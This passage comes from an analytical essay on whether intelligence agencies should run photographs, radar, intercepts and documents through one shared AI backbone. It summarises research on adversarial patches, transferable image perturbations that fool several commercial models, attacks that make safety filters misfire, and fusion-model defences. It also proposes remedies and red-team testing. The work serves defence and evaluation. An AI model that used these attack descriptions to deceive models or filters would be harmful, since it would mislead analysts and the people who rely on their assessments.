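Gupta and colleagues also note that attackers can use open models to prepare inputs and then try them on closed ones. This rehearsal is very useful because an adversary may get only one chance, but it doesn't guarantee that the object or file will reach the model in the intended form. In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, moving the patches by five pixels reduced the success rate from 73% to 55%. An agency that crops, compresses or rescales its images in an unusual way could unintentionally cause larger changes.

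A cover that stays in place works whenever a satellite passes, but an altered file has to replace the genuine one before anybody processes it. The dates, coordinates and descriptions in all the streams also have to agree, and a shared backbone doesn't help the adversary with that. If the photograph suggests that a launcher arrived on Tuesday but the intercepted fuel order is for the previous week, the mismatch could expose the deception.

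An invented example shows how much protection remains. Suppose an adversary tries to fake a missile site in every empty valley and has an even chance of getting an altered file into each of three streams. If the streams use separate, unknown models, each file that gets in deceives its model one time in five. The chance of success is one in ten per stream and one in a thousand for all three, which, as calculated earlier, leaves an 82% probability that the site is real after three matching reports. (The probabilities in this example leave out cases in which fakes in some streams coincide with ordinary false alarms in the others.)

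Now suppose that all three streams use one public backbone, and rehearsal raises the chance that a file works to nine in ten. The adversary is no better at getting files in, but the chance of faking all three reports rises to about 9%, and the probability that the site is real falls to about 5%. If the agency then made its collection systems harder to enter, cutting the chance of getting a file in from one in two to one in ten for each stream, the probability that the site is real would recover to about 86%. Secure collection can therefore make up for a shared backbone, provided that the adversary's chances in the three streams are independent.

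### Would a joint model notice the contradiction?

The best argument for sharing is that a model which receives every stream can compare them directly, while an analyst with three separate summaries can't. Munsell hopes to see through camouflage this way, by comparing the photograph with the radar image. If an adversary alters only one stream, a joint model might also detect that it doesn't match the others.

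A sufficiently accurate joint model could also provide stronger evidence than several correlated ones. Suppose it examines all three streams, issues a single report, finds 95% of real missile sites, and raises a false alarm in one empty valley in a thousand. Its report of a site would raise the probability that one is there from 1% to 91%. In the earlier example, where one false alarm in ten was common to all three streams, their agreement raised the probability to only about 50%. To match the 98% from three fully independent streams, the joint model would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 4,300. An agency would have to test it on about 20,000 empty valleys without a single false alarm to be 99% confident that the rate was that low.

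This argument depends on the joint model being much more accurate than the separate ones, and the evidence for that is indirect. AlphaEarth's advantage of about 24% over the next-best method comes from comparing whole systems, which doesn't isolate the benefit of combining sensors. The gain would also have to be far larger, because a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is 50 times lower than the 5% assumed for each separate stream.

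There is a little more evidence on contradictions. Huang and colleagues argue that it is hard to get an attack on a single sensor past systems that check visible and infrared images against each other. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on how the sensors work, not on measured detection rates.

The nearest measurement comes from Hu and Shi, who tested a defence that erased the patch from each image and filled in the gap. With this defence in place, attacks still succeeded 58% of the time against the infrared detector alone and 45% against the visible detector alone. The rate fell to 34% when an attack had to hide the vehicle from both detectors. The comparison is rough because the single-sensor tests used a different set of images. The defence also required knowing where the patch was. The benefit came from running two separate detectors and accepting a detection from either one, so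 the result supports keeping models apart at least as much as joining them.

Two attacks from 2026 used mismatches between visible and infrared images against detectors that combine them. Some of the patches that Huang and colleagues designed look uniform in visible light but form a high-contrast grid in infrared, which disrupts how the detector combines the two images. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes a related attack that uses camouflage in visible light and a difference in position between the two kinds of image. It succeeded by breaking the alignment the detector relied on.

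This is probably because developers train these detectors to find objects, not to report disagreements between sensors. The two sensors nearly always agree in ordinary training images, so a detector gets little practice with cases where one of them gives false data. General models can fail in the same way. In the tests of misleading messages described earlier, on-screen text often misled Qwen2.5-Omni about a sound, even though the model also received the sound itself.

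Developers could train a model to report contradictions, and an agency could test it by pairing a photograph of one valley with intercepts from another, or a genuine radar image with an altered photograph, and counting how often the model flagged the mismatch. The agency would also have to count false warnings, because genuine streams often seem to conflict, as when a launcher drives away between the photograph and the radar pass.

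## What would restore independence, and at what cost?

An agency can recover most of what it loses by sharing a model if it separates only some of its streams. In the earlier example, one false alarm in ten was common to all three streams, and three matching reports gave a probability of about 50% that the missile site was real. Suppose the photograph and the radio call still share a backbone, but something unrelated processes the newspaper paragraph. Those first two streams both report a site in about 0.7% of empty valleys, and the third wrongly agrees in one in twenty of those cases. If all three report a site, the probability that it is real is then about 94%. In the other example, with a 1% chance of an attack that fools every stream on the shared model, one independent stream raises the probability from 34% to about 89%.

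These figures assume that the third stream's mistakes are unrelated to those of the other two, which no change of software can guarantee. Three separate systems could still mistake an army construction unit for a missile unit. But the figures suggest that an agency with a limited budget should make one stream very different before making small changes to all of them.

| Remedy | Layer where it acts | Main cost |
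|---|---|---|
| A different vendor's model for each stream | Processing | A weaker model on some streams |
| Separate encoders, joined late | Processing | Possibly some accuracy, and more models to maintain |
| A suite of specialised models | Processing | Staff |
| An analyst who examines the raw material first | Processing and judgement | Analysts' time |
| A record of which model processed each report | None, but it reveals where independence is missing | Disclosure by contractors |
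| A test of joint failure | None, but it measures how much independence is left | Matched data on thousands of events |

None of these remedies acts on collection, so they don't help against a decoy that looks real to people and software alike.

### Different vendors for different streams

An agency that buys from several companies can choose the best model for each task, or it can deliberately use different models on different streams so that their results can be checked against each other. Only the second approach adds redundancy, because an agency that chooses by quality will use the same model for photographs and intercepts if that model is the best at both.

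Deliberately using different models means accepting a weaker one somewhere, but the loss may be small. Suppose the independent model on the newspaper stream raises a false alarm in 10% of empty valleys, twice the rate of the model it replaces, but finds real sites just as often. After three matching reports, the probability of a real site would still be about 88%, compared with 50% for three better models that share a tenth of their false alarms.

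The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, wants governments to buy a portfolio of models, compare several outputs on critical questions, and apply the strictest diversity rules to uses such as national security. The post cites as precedent a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two plants to be able to make each critical electronic component. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because a second plant protects the supply of a chip but doesn't protect against design errors if both plants make the same design. Both units on Ariane 5 had the same design error, and an agency that gets the same open model from two contractors has the same problem. Recognising part of this problem, prue also wants variety among contractors such as Palantir, as well as among the companies that train the models.

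Models from different vendors also make many of the same mistakes without being attacked, and switching vendors does little against the strongest recent attack on pictures. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered 1,000 photographs so that models would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They prepared the alterations on three open CLIP models, without querying the commercial models. They used the same fairly loose measure of success as the tests on overhead images.

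| Commercial model | Success when pixels could change by 16 brightness levels | Success at 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 52% |
| Claude 4.6 | 82% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 81% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 86% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 25% |

With four more commercial models included, the average at 16 levels was 77%. M-Attack, a 2025 method, averaged 36% on the same ten models using the same three CLIP models. A vendor's apparent resistance to transferred attacks can therefore disappear within a year, even if the attacker gains no better access.

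Nie and colleagues attribute the improvement to how models represent pictures internally. Previous attacks focused on the last layer of the open models, but several layers before it also connect pictures with words, and some of these resemble the layers of other companies' models more closely than the last one does. An alteration that works across all those layers depends less on the quirks of any one model.

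The attack's success rates on individual models imply a good deal of false agreement. At 16 levels, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 must all have been wrong about the same photographs in at least 40% of cases, or about 51% if their failures were independent. An analyst who gave one altered photograph to all three would often get three similar wrong descriptions. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high level of it.

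Using different encoders protects against an attack tuned to only one of them. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes altered images that made safety filters reject harmless content. The images worked 76% to 86% of the time on the filter the attacker had prepared them for, but less than 4% of the time on filters with other vision encoders. In the paper's scenario, the attacker is a rival company that doesn't want to disrupt its own filter, so it benefits when the images fail on other filters. An adversary trying to fool several vendors' models would choose a method designed to transfer between them.

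Both results concern pictures, but faking a missile site requires matching reports from several kinds of input. In the last invented example, an altered file worked on a separate, unknown model one time in five, and three matching reports left an 82% probability that the site was real. If the photograph works 77% of the time, that probability falls to about 57%. If the altered sounds and documents also worked 77% of the time, it would fall to about 8%. Nie and colleagues tested only pictures, however, and in the earlier tests of computer-optimised text, strings prepared on a Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude. Vendor diversity may therefore protect intercepts and documents more than photographs.

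### Separate encoders, joined late

An agency that wants one combined assessment can still keep its inputs separate for most of the process by using *late fusion*, in which each input has its own encoder and the system combines the results near the end. The alternative is *early fusion*, in which a model mixes the inputs at or near the start. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether late fusion is safer, though it should be in principle, because an altered photograph can't interfere with the radar encoder.

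Adding a second input doesn't by itself protect against a fault in the first. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show this for a linear model. In a simplified version, a camera and a radar each measure the length of the vehicle in the valley, as *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the model estimates

$$\hat y=g_1x_1+g_2x_2,\qquad g_1+g_2=1$$

When both sensors work, their measurements are equal and any weighted average of them is correct. Ordinary training therefore does not favour balanced weights. If it produces weights of 0.05 for the camera and 0.95 for the radar, a 10-metre error in the radar measurement shifts the estimate by 9.5 metres, compared with 5 metres under equal weights. A report that cites both sensors may therefore depend almost entirely on one of them.

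Kim and Ghosh corrupted one source at a time while training a system that detects objects around a car, which reduced the problem. The noise they used was random, though, while an attacker can choose the most damaging change.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found early fusion much less robust to such attacks than late fusion. In one test, models had to recognise an action from five video frames, one of which the researchers had altered. Accuracy fell from 71% to 23% with early fusion, but only from 74% to 67% with late fusion. In another test, models used video, sound and text to judge whether a film review was positive. When the sound was false, the early-fusion model was right 16% of the time and the late-fusion model 57%. Guessing would be right half the time, so even the late-fusion model was not much use.

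In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that early fusion was usually at least as robust as late fusion. Their models detected cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera and LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser. Early fusion was clearly more robust when the attack could change the whole photograph. The two designs were nearly equal under the other three attacks, which changed the LiDAR data or only the part of the photograph that contained cars. There was little difference between the designs after training on altered examples.

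Several differences between the experiments probably explain the conflict. In Yang's video test, four clean frames could outweigh the altered one, but Wang's models had one clean input and one altered one. The number of clean inputs mattered in the video test, where late fusion was right 47% of the time with two frames and 67% with five. Yang's late-fusion video model also averaged the answers for separate frames, while Wang's combined the encoders' features and processed them further, which gave false data more opportunity to spread. Wang's early-fusion model matched each distance measurement to its pixel in the photograph, so it could compare the two sensors point by point, whereas Yang's only put video frames side by side.

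Ordinary late fusion can also fail almost completely. In a larger test, Yang and colleagues used video, motion and sound to recognise what people were doing in kitchens. A model that averaged the three inputs' scores named the right verb 57% of the time, but its accuracy fell below 1% when an attack altered any one input. Averaging gives little protection if one false score can be extreme enough to outweigh two correct ones.

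Results were much better with an added component that compares the three inputs, estimates which one doesn't fit, and reduces its influence. Verb accuracy under attack recovered to 47–49%, even though the attacks were designed to account for the new component. On street scenes, the system detected cars with a precision score of 85 to 90 out of 100 under attack, compared with 91 without an attack.

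The component's usefulness depended on how much the inputs overlapped.

| Task | Altered input correctly identified | Unaltered inputs correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in street scenes | 94–98% | 96% |
| Judging film reviews | 86–95% | 95% |
| Recognising kitchen actions | 73–89% | 67% |

The street-scene inputs were a photograph and two maps of distance, which contain much of the same information. Intelligence sources such as a photograph, a fuel order and a road-closure notice have far less in common, so the kitchen test is probably the better guide to all-source work. In that test, the component wrongly flagged a third of the unaltered examples. A similar rate in an intelligence service would produce so many false warnings that analysts might ignore them.

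The component also detected attacks better when it compared the encoders' features than when it compared finished answers. In the kitchen test, using finished answers reduced detection to between 41% and 55%. An analyst who receives three finished summaries may likewise lack some of the information that would expose a mismatch. But the component can handle only one altered input. If an adversary alters two of three streams so that they agree, the genuine stream is the one that doesn't match the others.

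Newer work on late fusion has the same limit. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) tested models on two image views of the same financial data and concluded that late fusion helps mainly when the attacker can't alter both views. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026) found that a late-fusion model with three inputs was best at choosing the direction of a radio beam, but the paper tested faulty and missing sensors, not attacks. Neither paper used the large foundation models that an intelligence service might share between streams.

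For foundation models, "late fusion" can also mean a less independent design. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) uses the term for a separate image encoder that feeds into a language model, so the inputs still share the language model. In that study, models with separate encoders performed worse than early-fusion models of the same total size and for the same amount of computation, although the gap narrowed considerably as the language model grew.

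Processing radar images and photographs separately may reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all. *SAR Strikes Back* (2025) notes that studies of image classification disagree about whether it is better to combine the two halfway through processing or to combine only the final decisions. *SOMA-1M* (2026) reports that a model trained on visible and infrared images often misinterprets structures when reused on radar images, because radar views the ground from the side and produces speckled noise. An agency might therefore want a separate radar encoder even if independence were not a concern.

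Making a shared encoder harder to attack still leaves the streams dependent on it. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) improved robustness without changing the original encoders, and the image-cleaning method of Akbarian and colleagues requires no additional training. But when Wang and colleagues trained two-sensor models on attacks against one sensor, the models often became less robust to attacks on the other, and sometimes even to attacks on the same one.

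### A suite of specialised models

The most detailed proposal for keeping intelligence models separate comes from work on strategic warning, which means alerting a government to a crisis before it happens. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) sets out a three-phase plan, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The first phase is mainly about collecting better data.

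In the second phase, companies and agencies would build several models using different methods and data. One company might search public sources for signs of unrest in the Middle East, and another for signs of unrest in Southeast Asia. Agencies would train their own models on secret data about particular groups or individuals. The models' outputs would be "data points for the analyst rather than a source of finished intelligence", and analysts would compare them with each other and with traditional reports.

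Comparing models that work in different ways is meant partly to reduce bias and partly to solve practical problems. Separate models avoid the need to combine data with different levels of secrecy, and they make results easier to trace to their sources. Using several suppliers also keeps prices down and prevents the government from committing too early to one company.

The costs are mostly for people. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare each phase with official estimates for new US military space organisations.

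| | Staff | Initial cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite of separate models | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| Later integrated platform | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

On these figures, the suite would cost roughly twice as much as the platform over ten years. The figures are only analogies, and they leave out much of the cost of training models, which is lower for the suite. Training a specialised model might take up to 60 megawatt-hours of electricity, while training one of the size intended for the platform might take 1,500 or more, enough for 25 specialised models.

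The third phase would replace the suite with one simulation platform, built by a single company, that could work out how different causes of conflict interact. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that combining so much data makes results harder to trace and explain, and they call smaller, more focused models "architecturally the better choice". An agency would also lose much of the comparison between models that made the suite attractive. It could reduce this loss by continuing to run a few of the old models as a check, but it would then save less on staff.

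The suite wouldn't guarantee independence either. Suppliers with different regions and training data could still start from the same public language model. Their fine-tuned versions might then have very similar internal representations, as the Llama 3 versions did in the earlier experiment. A contract would have to explicitly require different base models.

### Looking first, and keeping a record

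An analyst who examines the raw photograph before reading the model's description provides a check that is largely independent of the model. This is especially useful against altered files. Nie and colleagues changed the descriptions models produced while keeping each photograph's general appearance, so a person would still see the original scene. An analyst who reads "grain silo" first may look for a silo. Writing down a judgement before opening the model's report would make that influence easier to detect.

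Restoring independence also takes time, which agencies hope to save by using AI. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that people will always have to validate information and know where it came from, but they see an advantage in involving people later so that staff can do other work. However, people who come in only after the models have finished can no longer give a reading uninfluenced by the models' output.

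As a compromise, agencies could have a person examine one stream for each important claim. If the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, the calculation at the start of this section applies, and that check can recover most of the lost confidence. The person should probably examine photographs or recordings, since radar images are hard for people to interpret. Choosing the stream at random would prevent an adversary from knowing which one a person will examine.

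Human analysts also make shared mistakes, as when they explained away the wall in Curveball's case. Ideally, the person examining the photograph would not know what was in the intercept.

Where human checks are too expensive, an agency can at least record which model processed each report. In the US, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and Directive 206 requires finished analytic products to cite their sources. An agency could extend these citations to include the encoder and language model, their versions, the public models they came from, and whether anyone had examined the raw material.

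With this information, analysts could give two reports from one backbone less weight than two independent confirmations, though not necessarily as little as one. At the invented rates used so far, one report has a likelihood ratio of 16, and two independent reports have a ratio of 256. If the two reports share one false alarm in ten, the ratio is about 91. If there is also a 1% chance of an attack that makes both reports false, the ratio can't exceed 64, however rare ordinary errors are.

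Contractors may not want to disclose which base model they use, and some may not know the full history of the model they bought. Contracts could require disclosure, and agencies could compare models' mistakes to look for undisclosed shared origins. Balakrishnan and colleagues already want every developer to supply a card listing the model's assumptions and limitations, and developers could add the model's origins to that card.

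A record helps only if people use it. One of the Iraqi sources had a fabricator notice, but his report was still used. A system that automatically warned analysts when two cited reports relied on the same underlying AI model would be more reliable than a footnote.

### How to test for joint failure

An agency could measure how much independence it has lost by comparing two complete systems on the same events, one in which all three streams share a backbone and one in which each stream's backbone has different ancestry and, as far as possible, different training data. The main result would be the joint false-alarm rate, meaning how often all three streams report the same event when it did not happen.

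The test needs photographs, recordings and texts that concern the same real events. Such data are available for cameras and radar. *SOMA-1M* is a large set of aligned radar and optical images, and *M4-SAR* (2025) provides paired images for testing object detection. Neither includes matching radio calls or newspaper reports. Researchers outside government might use ship arrivals at ports, since the ships appear in satellite images and local news and make radio transmissions. An agency could use its own archives.

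Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest testing models on what analysts knew before Pearl Harbor, the 11 September attacks and the Arab Spring. That might show whether a model would have detected important warnings, but a few famous events can't be used to estimate the rate of joint failure. A language model will also have learned from its training data how those events turned out. A fair test needs cases too recent or obscure for the models to have learned their outcomes, including many in which nothing happened.

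The two systems should be equally accurate on each stream. Otherwise, a lower joint false-alarm rate might only mean that one system had better models. Researchers could adjust how much evidence each stream requires before it reports an event, so that both systems have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate on each stream. They should also run the systems without this adjustment, because a shared model that is much more accurate might still be the better choice.

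Next, a team of attackers should try to make each system report a false event. The team should have the same budget in both cases:

- the number of files it can alter in each stream, and by how much
- its computing time and the number of trial queries
- what it knows about the models, such as their public ancestors

The attackers could use their whole budget on the shared system's one backbone, but against the separate system they would have to divide it among three or find an attack that transfers. They should also know about any defences, since several of those described earlier worked well only against attackers who hadn't prepared for them.

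People who don't know which system wrote the reports should then compare them. A joint false alarm should count only if the reports agree on what happened, where and roughly when. The researchers should also count joint misses, because an adversary may care more about hiding a launcher than about faking one.

The joint rate can be compared with the rate that independent errors would produce:

$$R=\frac{P(\text{all three report the same false event})}{f_1f_2f_3}$$

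*f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the streams' individual false-alarm rates. If the errors are independent and every false alarm concerns the same event, *R* is 1. In the example where all three streams share one false alarm in ten, *R* is about 41.

Comparing the shared system with the separate one could take far fewer cases than the 37,000 needed to show that joint false alarms are as rare as independence implies. With the invented rates, 2,000 uneventful cases would produce about ten joint false alarms in the shared system and probably none in the separate one. But real cases vary in difficulty, which would raise both systems' rates of joint false alarms. If those rates were 1.6% for the shared system and 1.1% for the separate one, the agency would need about 8,000 cases per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

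The agency should also test a cheaper arrangement in which two streams share a backbone and the third relies on a person or an unrelated model. If this arrangement's joint false-alarm rate under attack is close to that of the fully separate system, the agency can keep the shared backbone and avoid most of the expense.
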